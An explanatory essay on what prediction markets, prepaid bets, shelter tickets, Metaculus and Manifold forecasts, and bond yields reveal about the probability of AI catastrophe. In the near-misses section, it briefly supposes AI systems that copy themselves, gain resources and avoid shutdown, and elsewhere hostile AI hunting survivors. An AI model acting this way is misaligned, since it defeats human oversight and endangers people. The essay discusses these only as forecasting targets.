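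Real betting prices reflect the return traders want for waiting to be paid. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a Polymarket betting contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, the side betting against it cost about 96 cents. A trader certain of collecting a dollar would earn only 4.2% at that price for locking up money for most of a year, so the price is consistent with nobody expecting the event. Read as a probability, however, it implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming, more than the XPT's experts gave AI extinction by 2100. From contracts on near-certain outcomes, Gebele and Matthes estimated that traders required average annual returns of 3.1% to 6.9%, depending on the method. At those rates, even people sure that a four-year catastrophe contract would pay nothing would not sell it for less than about 11 to 23 cents.

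### Interest, survivors and the year 2100

Some platforms now pay traders interest while they wait for a bet to settle. Kalshi, the main federally licensed prediction market in the United States, pays 3.5% on cash and open positions to customers with an average balance of at least $250. For a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere, this cuts the cost of waiting to half a percentage point a year.

The payout also becomes more useful if the contract covers AI catastrophe, which most people might survive, rather than extinction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a winner couldn't use the money. The table keeps the probability at 3% throughout and shows what a buyer and a seller who both believe it would accept:

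| Contract | Interest paid by platform | Highest bid | Lowest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 4 years | None | 0 | 17.3 cents |
| Extinction, 4 years | 3.5% | 0 | 4.9 cents |
| Catastrophe, 4 years | None | 1.8 cents | 17.3 cents |
| Catastrophe, 4 years | 3.5% | 2.1 cents | 4.9 cents |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | None | 0.1 cents | 95.0 cents |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 3.5% | 1.5 cents | 33.0 cents |

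Paying interest on traders' stakes brings sellers' prices closer to their real beliefs, but it doesn't help buyers of an extinction contract, who couldn't collect. If a catastrophe would leave survivors, people have a reason to buy, but sellers still lose money by waiting unless their stakes earn interest. With a four-year deadline, a market needs both interest and possible survivors before people with moderate views will trade. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.38% would sell to a buyer who puts it at 3.5% if stakes earned interest, but without interest the buyer would have to put it above 25%.

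For a 2100 contract, even the half-point shortfall in interest, compounded over 74 years, leads to an offer of 33 cents. The economist Antweiler proposed in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* that operators invest traders' deposits in a diversified portfolio, so that the money earns what it would have earned elsewhere. This would fix the seller's problem if the portfolio matched what each trader wanted. The buyer would still probably die of ordinary causes before 2100, so they would have to care about what their heirs would win.

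Some experimental evidence supports paying interest. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated markets with language models as traders and compared deadlines of four days and two years. Interest removed about 83% of the longer deadline's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. But without interest, the longer deadline distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, while Page and Clemen found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 points among real traders. Language models may be more patient or more rational than people, so the size of the benefit in real markets is uncertain.

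Maresca explains that interest also only partly solves the problem. Platforms pay it on a position's current value, so a trader earns less interest whenever the price falls, and traders who would otherwise buy stocks may want more than a savings rate. Polymarket pays 4%, but in March 2026 it did so only on 13 listed questions about elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none about AI.

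### Thin trading and long shots

A market price is more trustworthy when many people have money at stake. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found that among 46,282 Kalshi contracts that had each attracted at least $1,000, the median amount staked was about $9,000. In a market that small, one enthusiastic trader can set the price, and a professional who spots a mistake in it can't earn enough to justify correcting it.

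Even when two sides do trade, the price is only a loose guide to the average trader's belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders stake all their money on the side they prefer. If the price is *p*, the average belief could be anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². For a contract at 10 cents, that is 1% to 19%. Other economists have shown that the price equals the average belief when traders are more cautious about the size of their bets and their beliefs are symmetrically spread, but nobody can check whether those conditions hold in a particular market.

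People also overpay for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. Buyers of Kalshi contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. These prices came from the last ten days before each market closed, so the cost of waiting can't explain the losses. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern by assuming modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found in 41.6 million Kalshi trades that people systematically bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle as "no". A market on AI catastrophe would presumably be one of those.

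How much to shrink a low price to correct for this bias depends on how researchers weight the trades. Using 588 million trades on Polymarket, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, though the uncertainty range included zero. Weighting each contract equally gave a loss of 6.3%. Weighting each event equally, with all the candidates in one election counted as a single event, gave a gain of 4.1%. If the returns applied evenly across low prices, a 5-cent price would mean a probability of about 2% on Kalshi's figures, and 4.0%, 4.7% or 5.2% on Polymarket's. The bias appeared in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sport, so nobody knows which correction would suit AI catastrophe.

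### The value of a dollar and the cause of a disaster

Traders care how much their winnings will be worth to them, and a disaster may change that. If survivors have lost their homes and savings, a dollar could matter three times as much to them as it does now, so traders would buy the contract as insurance. In the four-year catastrophe market with interest, the highest bid would rise from 2.1 to 6.2 cents even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed. If shops have closed and people barter for food, a dollar is worth less and the bid falls.

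The odds in a recent bet on a happier outcome aren't a clean probability either, even though everyone involved would expect to be alive to settle it. According to the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. The odds imply a 20% chance. But people in a country growing that fast would probably be much richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. If a dollar won in that world were worth half of one lost in the ordinary world, MacAskill's side would need to believe the chance was above 33% for the bet to raise their expected well-being.

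Somebody also has to decide whether AI caused the disaster. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours unless someone disputes it, and a disputed case can go to a vote. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to improve a virus that kills a billion people. Voters might blame the AI, the terrorists or the laboratory that sold them equipment. If a buyer expects only a 60% chance of a "yes" ruling after a real AI catastrophe, the bid falls by another 40%. A price is at best an estimate of the ruling, and a disaster that large might prevent anyone from making one.

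### Paying the pessimist first

Pessimists can't collect after the end of the world, but optimists can pay them beforehand. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

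The terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* settle many of the ambiguities. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI system under their control, but not if somebody builds one and turns it loose. If Yudkowsky dies, his debt passes to his main heir, if that heir inherited more than $200. This last term addresses a problem raised by a commenter on Joshua Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future*, that a personal bet on extinction by a certain date is otherwise also a bet on one's own death.

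To find the probability at which neither side gains, let *r* be the annual return after inflation that each could earn elsewhere. Yudkowsky got $100 and repays $200 only if the world survives, so the break-even probability of extinction is

$$q = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{T}}{2}$$

For money alone to justify the bet, Yudkowsky's probability should be above this figure and Caplan's below it. Caplan made a similar bet in 2026 with Greg Colbourn, a campaigner who wants to pause AI development, paying $250 now for $500 after inflation in 2030, as he reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Before that, Vasco Grilo had given €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI in return for Colbourn's promise of €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Grilo set out the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. The break-even probabilities are:

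| Bet | Years | If money earns 2% a year | If money earns 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13 | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 3.7 | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | just under 4 | 46% | 39% |

Over 13 years, the choice between two ordinary interest rates changes the break-even probability sixfold. At a real rate of 5.5%, that probability is zero, because $100 would double without any bet. Caplan therefore calls the bet primarily one that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, and he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. The two shorter bets depend much less on interest, so their odds are better evidence of what the bettors believed.

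The odds don't measure belief in extinction alone, because the optimist also has to worry about not being paid. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if at least 60% of the repayment arrived, and expected about 90%. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, so almost all of the expected 10% shortfall came from doubt that Colbourn would pay. Someone who fears default will demand better odds, and an outsider who sees only the odds can't tell that fear from a fear of AI.

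Collateral would remove the doubt about repayment, but it would also defeat the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to guarantee repayment, he would lose the use of more money than he had received. Without collateral, the optimist is lending to someone who expects extinction before repayment is due and has a strong reason to spend the money first. Commenters on Grilo's bet raised both objections. One also argued that a pessimist could do better by borrowing from a bank, since a bank loan wouldn't have to be repaid after extinction either. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get such a loan, and that his main motive was to show that he was serious. Yudkowsky wasn't betting for profit either. The terms of his bet required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's winning record to keep the world from ending.

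Prepaid bets can therefore show that someone holds an unusual view strongly enough to put money on it publicly. To estimate a probability from them, we would need many people betting at competing odds without seeking publicity, as well as reliable repayment and interest rates known in advance. The same difficulty affects attempts to infer AI risk from the prices of long-term loans and government bonds.

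### Tickets to a shelter

The economist Robin Hanson looked for something people could buy today that would keep its value until just before a catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a shelter in a mine, stocked with years of food and power and always occupied by people with survival skills and a few dozen amateurs. Each ticket would give an amateur a place for a particular period, and people could trade tickets years ahead. If people became more afraid of a disaster in 2035, tickets for 2035 would rise in price.

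Ticket prices would also move with interest rates and general wealth, so Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* adds a matching resort that is just as plain and offers no protection. The disaster indicator is the number of resort tickets that people will exchange for one refuge ticket. A simple model shows what it would measure. Let *v* be what a night's stay is worth, *d* the chance that a disaster closes the refuge that night, *s* the improvement in the holder's chance of survival from being inside, and *L* the money value they put on their life. Then

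$$\text{ratio} = 1 + \frac{d \times s \times L}{v}$$

Suppose a night is worth $50, a life is valued at $10 million and the refuge raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster then adds $5 to the price of a refuge ticket, making it 1.1 times the price of a resort ticket. If the refuge raises the chance of survival by only one point, the same danger adds 10 cents and the ratio is 1.002.

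The indicator thus measures the chance of a disaster multiplied by how much a shelter would help. It could work well for pandemics and nuclear war, but it would reflect almost none of the risk from the AI scenarios that some XPT participants feared most, in which a hostile system searches for survivors. Fox points out that the tickets also matter only if people have time to reach the shelter and the staff still honour them.

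To address some of these problems, Hanson suggested that refuges sell several tickets for each place, in order of priority, in case some holders fail to arrive. He argued that prices would stay useful as long as there was a substantial chance that the staff would honour the tickets. The most valuable version would sell some tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, and others that are valid only if it doesn't. Comparing the two ratios would show whether traders thought the policy made disaster more likely, even if nobody knew the exact probability. Hanson estimated that a $2 million shelter could hold 36 people for four years, at under $14,000 per person per year, and accepted that somebody would have to subsidise the system to get the information.

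### Near misses and smaller disasters

Stuart Armstrong, in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, identifies a problem that refuge tickets don't solve. Traders who overestimate the risk of extinction lose money year after year, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes. Pessimists therefore gradually drop out of the market, whether or not they are right. Armstrong suggests trading on near misses, such as large meteors passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and accidents in biological laboratories. These happen repeatedly and leave people alive to collect, so optimists and pessimists both lose money when they are wrong.

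For AI, the obvious near miss to bet on is the question from the 2023 collaboration about whether testers will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics gave this a 1% chance and the concerned group 25%, so the two sides have reason to bet against each other, and the deadline is close enough for interest to matter little. The price would be a reasonable guide to the chance of the near miss, but estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires the probability that a near miss becomes one. If traders expect ten near misses in a decade and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the risk is about 1%. If each has a one-in-50 chance, it is 18%. The two sides mostly disagree about this second probability, which the market doesn't price.

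Markets on smaller AI disasters leave a similar gap, although there is a theory for bridging it. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding *x* deaths falls in proportion to *x* raised to a negative power:

$$P(\text{deaths} > x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose a market gives a 5% chance to an AI disaster that kills more than a million people. AI catastrophe requires about 800 times as many deaths. If the tail exponent α is 0.5, the implied chance of catastrophe is 0.18%, and if α is 1, it is 0.006%. Researchers can estimate α for wars and earthquakes from long records, but they have no record of AI disasters. A deliberate takeover might also have little in common with smaller accidents. Smaller disasters could even make a large one less likely by frightening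 governments into regulating AI, as some LEAP forecasters expected.

These markets would still be worth having. A bet on whether an AI disaster will kill a thousand people by 2030 would be settled soon, the winners would be alive to collect, and the result could count against either side. Such bets would help identify which traders understand how AI systems fail in practice, even if they couldn't show how often such failures grow into larger disasters.

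Some of Fox's readers worried that large markets on disasters would pay people to cause them, and one predicted that somebody would soon do something horrible to win a bet. Another replied that anyone can already bet against an oil company and blow up its pipeline, yet terrorists don't seem to finance themselves that way. Contracts with $9,000 at stake give people little incentive to cause a disaster, but a market large enough to produce reliable prices would give them more.

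## What do actual markets and forecasting sites show?

People have bet on AI disasters for years, but hardly any have used real money. Most available figures come from the forecasting site Metaculus and Manifold, a market where users bet a play currency called mana. Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi, the largest real-money platforms, appears to offer a contract on AI catastrophe or extinction.

### Metaculus

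Metaculus users approach AI catastrophe in steps. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked about a fall of that size within five years from any cause. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* then covers whether AI would be responsible, and other questions cover extinction. These were the combined forecasts:

| Question | Date | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
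| Population falls by 10% or more within five years, by 2100 | Late 2025 | 413 | 35% |
| If a global catastrophe happens, AI is the cause | June 2026 | 468 | 25% |
| If an AI catastrophe happens, it kills 95% or more | June 2026 | 329 | 30% |
| If the population falls below 400 million by 2100, extinction follows within 20 years | Late 2025 | 44 | 22% |
| AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | October 2025 | 76 | 2% |
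| Humans are extinct five years after AGI arrives | October 2025 | 142 | 2% |
| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | November 2025 | 1,700 | 1% |

Multiplying the first two forecasts gives an 8.8% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, which lies between the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12%. Multiplying that by the third gives a 2.6% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 95% of humanity. Both results are rough because different people answered each question and some of the answers are months apart.

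The extinction forecasts don't fit together well. In *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), 76 people put the chance at 2%. In *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), 1,700 people put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%. The first outcome is slightly broader, since it would include a case with 4,000 survivors. But for both figures to be right, some people would have to survive until 2100 in at least half the cases where AI reduced the population below 5,000. The gap may be larger than these rounded figures show.

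Forecasts about AGI create the same problem. In June 2026, about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by June 2041. The 142 people who answered *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) put the risk of extinction at 2%. Together, these forecasts imply a 1.5% chance of extinction by 2046, more than the 1% for the whole century.

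The 2% for AI reducing humanity below 5,000 is also hard to reconcile with the 2.6% for an AI disaster that kills 95%. Together, the two figures imply that about three-quarters of such disasters would go on to kill nearly everyone else. Yet users gave only a 22% chance of extinction if the population fell below 400 million, which is roughly what a 95% loss would leave. Someone could hold both views if they expect a hostile AI to hunt down survivors, but not if they expect AI to cause harm mainly through war or disease.

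The questions also differ in the role AI must play. The catastrophe question requires the disaster to result principally from the use of AI systems. The question about 5,000 survivors requires only that the disaster would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the previous year. A lethal virus that terrorists designed using AI would meet the second condition more easily than the first.

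The combined forecasts also hide wide disagreement. When only 44 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, the median was 1.0% and the mean was 19.1%. If everyone counted equally, the more worried half must have answered about 37% on average. The forecast that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity has fallen from 45%, when 241 people had answered, to 30%.

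Weighting forecasters by their track records once made a large difference to Metaculus's estimates of catastrophic risk. In 2023, the Community Prediction on the site's Ragnarök questions implied a 12.2% chance that some disaster would kill at least 95% of humanity by 2100. The Metaculus Prediction, which took past accuracy into account until the site retired it, implied 3.7%. The two had almost identical scores on ordinary questions.

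### Manifold's play-money markets

In June 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance that AI wipes out humanity before 2100 at 14%, seven times the Metaculus forecast for a slightly wider event. The market was active, with 814 traders and 4.2 million mana in trading volume, but its traders had weak incentives to be accurate. People who bet on extinction can never collect if they are right, and those who bet against it must wait 74 years. *The curve of AI death* argues that such markets "trade more like opinion polls". A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of similar bets, called them "mana-weighted polls".

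*The curve of AI death* offers an alternative: a set of markets on disasters of increasing size, most of which would leave people alive to collect their winnings. The table gives the April 2025 prices for a single AI disaster before 2040. The last column gives the share of disasters of each size that would reach the next size if the prices were probabilities.

| Deaths, at least | Price | Share reaching the next size |
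|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 81% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 86% |
| 1 million | 25% | 72% |
| 10 million | 18% | 89% |
| 100 million | 16% | 44% |
| 1 billion | 7% | – |

These prices are coherent, because larger disasters are never priced as more likely than smaller ones. They are also very pessimistic. AI catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths, so the prices imply a probability between 7% and 16% by 2040. The XPT's AI experts gave it 5% by 2050. *The curve of AI death* predicts a power law, and if these prices followed one, the tail exponent would be about 0.15. With an exponent of 0.5, the 78% chance of 100 deaths would imply only a 0.02% chance of a billion.

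The numbers come from very little trading. The Manifold market *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* had nine traders and a volume of 262 mana. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana, so one newcomer could have bet nearly four times the market's volume without spending any money.

Prices in thinly traded markets are sometimes inconsistent with each other. In an earlier Manifold series on disasters before 2029, a disaster that killed at least 10,000 people traded at 56% and one that killed at least 1,000 traded at 55%, although every disaster of the first kind is also one of the second. A trader could have bought "yes" on 1,000 deaths for 55 mana and "no" on 10,000 deaths for 44. The pair cost 99 mana and would pay at least 100 whatever happened. But the guaranteed profit was only one mana, paid years later, and buying more than a few shares would have moved the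 prices enough to remove it. With fewer than 15 traders in each market, nobody had corrected the prices.

Prices for different dates can conflict in the same way. At about the same time, one Manifold market gave a 13% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, while others gave 12% to 13% for the same event before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. Taken literally, these prices imply no added risk between 2030 and 2150. Another version of the 2030 question stood at 5%.

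In March 2025, Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* was also at 5%. Extinction would meet that threshold, so anyone who believed the most pessimistic extinction market and expected the end to come within three months should have priced this one near 13%. Yudkowsky commented that most such disasters would kill everyone, and treated the bet as covering only the case where AI kills half a billion people and Manifold still works well enough to pay. A trader who reasons this way will pay less than the probability they assign to the event.

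Only two people traded on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*. Their prices in May 2026 gave a 45% chance that AI would cut the population below 5,000 by 2100 if people shut down a power-seeking AI system before 2050, and 13% if they didn't. The chance was 13% if revenue from deep learning kept doubling every two years until 2030, and 5% if it didn't. The overall probability must lie between the two figures in each pair, so it must be 13%. Apart from rounding, that would require both traders to be certain that revenue will keep doubling and that nobody will shut down a power-seeking system before 2050.

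The resolution rules leave other gaps. In the markets on disaster size, the AI must have shown malice, recklessness or poor judgement, so harm from correctly following authorised orders doesn't count. When a reader asked about a laboratory that uses AI to design a virus and accidentally starts a pandemic, the markets' creator hadn't decided whether that would count. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts a disaster that a person orders and the AI plans, but not one where the AI only helps with research. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* excludes accidents whose operators knew the risks and ignored them. Its eight traders gave 15% for the period before 2040, compared with 25% for a million deaths in the markets on disaster size. The stricter rules could explain the difference, but so could the small number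 of traders.

### Real money and the law

Real-money platforms have grown quickly but have not filled this gap. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that monthly trading rose from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to more than $20 billion in January 2026. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to the January 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The same article lists whether AI will be misaligned among the important questions that the platforms neglect, and suggests that long deadlines and disputes over settlement deter the platforms.

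Existing contracts about AI cover subjects such as company valuations, not catastrophe. Traders had exchanged $319,365 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* by November 2026. In October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* reported the price of another AI contract. Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with a median volume of $82,000.

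Bettors are willing to bet on disasters. Aeon reports that they had staked more than $1.2 million on the spread and political consequences of wildfires by the middle of one January, and The Nation puts Polymarket's bets on an American strike against Iran at over $529 million. These were near-term events, so winners could expect to collect within weeks.

A 2010 amendment to the Commodity Exchange Act allowed the U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission to prohibit contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The list doesn't include death in itself. A contract on a terrorist attack that used AI could clearly be prohibited, but one on an accidental loss of control over AI might not be. The commission's attitude matters as much as the list, since sports betting flourishes even though the list includes gaming.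 *Mantic Monday* describes American regulators as relaxed about sport but hostile to bets on war, which Polymarket could offer because it operated offshore. *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (Burch, July 2026) still called the platforms' regulatory status "contested".

The platforms also cancel or remove some markets themselves. Kalshi took $54 million in bets on when Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. After American and Israeli air strikes killed him in February 2026, it cancelled and refunded the bets, saying that it didn't allow betting on death. A contract that pays when 800 million people die would break the same policy. Polymarket removed a market on a nuclear detonation after traders had exchanged close to $1 million in a few hours, according to a 404 Media report quoted in *Everything is gambling now*. Because a platform might cancel a disaster contract, traders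 have another reason to doubt that it would pay.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Manifold describes its prices as accurate to within four percentage points on average. That is respectable for an election, but the XPT's superforecasters and experts differed by only 2.6 points on AI extinction, so prices with that average error could be too imprecise to distinguish between their forecasts. A contract priced at 4% might correspond to a true probability anywhere from 0% to 8%.

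Real money doesn't obviously guarantee accuracy either. Manifold, which uses play money, reports that it beat every other prediction market on the 2022 US midterm elections, and The Intercept (2025) cites the major markets' errors on the same elections as one reason to doubt them. It also points to who trades. Kalshi had about 400,000 users on the day after the 2024 presidential election but only 27,000 to 32,000 daily users by the following June, and users of both platforms reportedly include many cryptocurrency enthusiasts. Trading has since grown enormously, but mostly in markets about sport and current events.

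Some of the accuracy on current events comes from people with inside knowledge. One Polymarket account turned about $33,000 into $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces seized him. *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is unfair to other traders but makes prices more informative. Staff at an AI company might have similar knowledge about a dangerous system due for release next month, but nobody has such knowledge about 2100.

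A platform's record is also an average over markets that attract enough traders to correct mistakes and resolve soon enough for the site to score them. It is almost no evidence of how accurate a market is when it has nine traders, a 2040 deadline and no similar questions that have resolved. Five of the seven Metaculus questions have more than 100 forecasters, which limits any one person's influence, but those forecasters get no useful feedback on extinction either.

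### Interest rates as a forecast

Interest rates provide a market forecast even without a contract on AI. People and institutions lend money for ten or thirty years, and they have less reason to lend if they expect humanity to die out before the loan is due.

Let δ be the chance of extinction in a given year, *r* the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and ρ the rate that would persuade people to lend if they were sure to survive and their incomes were steady. A lender who gives up a dollar today gets 1 + *r* dollars next year, but can use them only with probability 1 − δ. The lender is indifferent when

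$$(1-\delta)(1+r) = 1+\rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \rho + \delta$$

Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk therefore adds about one point to the real interest rate. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is a yearly chance of

$$1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 1.05\%$$

so investors who shared Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would demand at least another point on ten-year loans.

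The XPT forecasts would have much smaller effects. Spread evenly over 78 years, the experts' 3% adds about 0.04 percentage points and the superforecasters' 0.38% adds 0.005. Bond prices might be evidence against the view that extinction is coming soon, but they can't settle the dispute between the experts and the superforecasters.

Expected growth raises interest rates as well, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Economists usually write the whole relationship as

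$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

where *g* is the expected growth of consumption, σ is the uncertainty about it, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, one extra point of growth adds two points to the interest rate, as much as a 2% yearly chance of extinction.

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish build their case on this equation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains that saving matters less if the future holds either complete abundance or human extinction, so the prospect of either should raise real interest rates. A low rate would be evidence that investors expect neither, but a high rate could reflect either. According to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Chow and colleagues support the growth half of the argument with data from many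 countries. Medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out faster. There is no comparable data for the extinction half.

A low rate is weaker evidence than this suggests, because some AI risks push rates down. Uncertainty does, since worried people save more. So does a disaster that leaves survivors poor, because a dollar would be worth more to them. Suppose investors see a 1% yearly chance of an AI disaster that they would survive with half their income. If γ is 2, a dollar would matter four times as much to them afterwards, and the effect on the interest rate is

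$$-0.01 \times (2^2 - 1) = -3 \text{ percentage points}$$

A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise interest rates by only one percentage point. Investors who feared both equally would accept lower rates than investors who feared neither, so low yields don't rule out that investors fear AI catastrophe.

Other forces also move interest rates by much more than the effect in question. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1% in 2021 to more than 2% in late 2023, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to bring down inflation. Attributing that whole rise to fear of extinction would have implied a 26% risk of extinction over ten years.

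It is also unclear whose opinion the yields represent. Central banks, pension funds and commercial banks hold government bonds for reasons that have little to do with the far future. A worried household can act on its belief by borrowing, but it usually pays over a percentage point more than the government, which would cancel the gain even for someone who shares Hubinger's estimate. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily, and takes this as a sign that they aren't serious. *The curve of AI death* answers that heavy debt is a bad strategy even for people who expect AI soon, since it leaves them much worse off if the world survives.

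### Bond yields around AI releases

Changes in yields may be more informative than their level, because researchers can compare the changes with the dates of AI news. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. An earlier version of their paper, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, found the same pattern, including in corporate bonds.

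To check that other news wasn't responsible, they compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates, dropped up to three releases at a time, and controlled for economic surprises and market volatility. They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell significantly only around releases where the date moved earlier.

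If investors feared extinction from AI, or expected it to bring explosive growth, such releases should have raised yields. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the fall in yields means that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly probability investors gave to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs to save, and bond prices can't be used to tell the two apart.

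The second reading is hard to believe. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered the yearly probability by 0.098 points, it would have fallen by 2.9 points in total. It would have had to be at least 2.9% a year in late 2022, or about 26% over a decade, before most investors had heard of ChatGPT. The effects may instead have faded after six weeks, in which case they were not lasting changes of opinion about human survival.

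Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations that don't involve lower growth or less danger. Profits from AI may go mainly to rich people who save most of their income and buy safe bonds. Progress in AI may also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by Howard Kung and James Paron, argues. Wachter and Wachter infer high expected growth from technology companies' spending on AI, which suggests optimism. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

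Comparing two bonds that mature on the same day can show that extinction risk isn't the whole explanation for a change in their prices. Extinction would make both bonds worthless, so a higher chance of it should lower both prices by the same proportion. If the ratio between the prices changes, investors must have changed their minds about something that matters in futures where people survive. An unchanged ratio doesn't prove that extinction risk was the cause, because a higher chance of unlimited abundance would leave it unchanged too.

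## Do forecasts made by AI systems add evidence?

Few people trade on AI catastrophe, and bond prices reflect too many other things to isolate its probability. An AI forecaster can estimate that probability directly in a few minutes, and anyone can check its record on ordinary questions. By September 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as superforecasters when predicting a few months ahead, and the Forecasting Research Institute had begun publishing AI-generated probabilities of AI catastrophe.

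### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that takes them through a research process. The company Cassi AI makes one of the most accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
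2. The program retrieves articles and filters them for relevance and recency.
3. Several models each produce a forecast with reasons.
4. Another model analyses the reasons and produces a final probability.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a similar system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes and $8 in fees, it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. Its explanation listed several things that would all have to go right, including treatments for more than 200 viruses, regulatory approval, and public willingness to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness.

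A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is only weak evidence that any of them is right, because all three could draw on the same public material and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

Developers can improve these systems by testing them repeatedly on past events. They give a system only the information that was available on some past date, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and run it again. This doesn't work with people, who can't forget an outcome once they know it.

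### The record in 2026

Three comparisons with people support the claim that AI has caught up:

| Test | People | AI systems | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, market questions | 39 superforecasters | Cassi AI's system | 57 resolved for the superforecasters | AI 76.6, people 75.6 |
| Metaculus Cup, summer | Hundreds of entrants, including AI systems | | About 50 | AI first, second and fifth |
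| Metaculus professionals against bots, summer | Team of 10 | Best 10 of 274 | Not the same set as the Cup | People ahead by 0.26 points a question |

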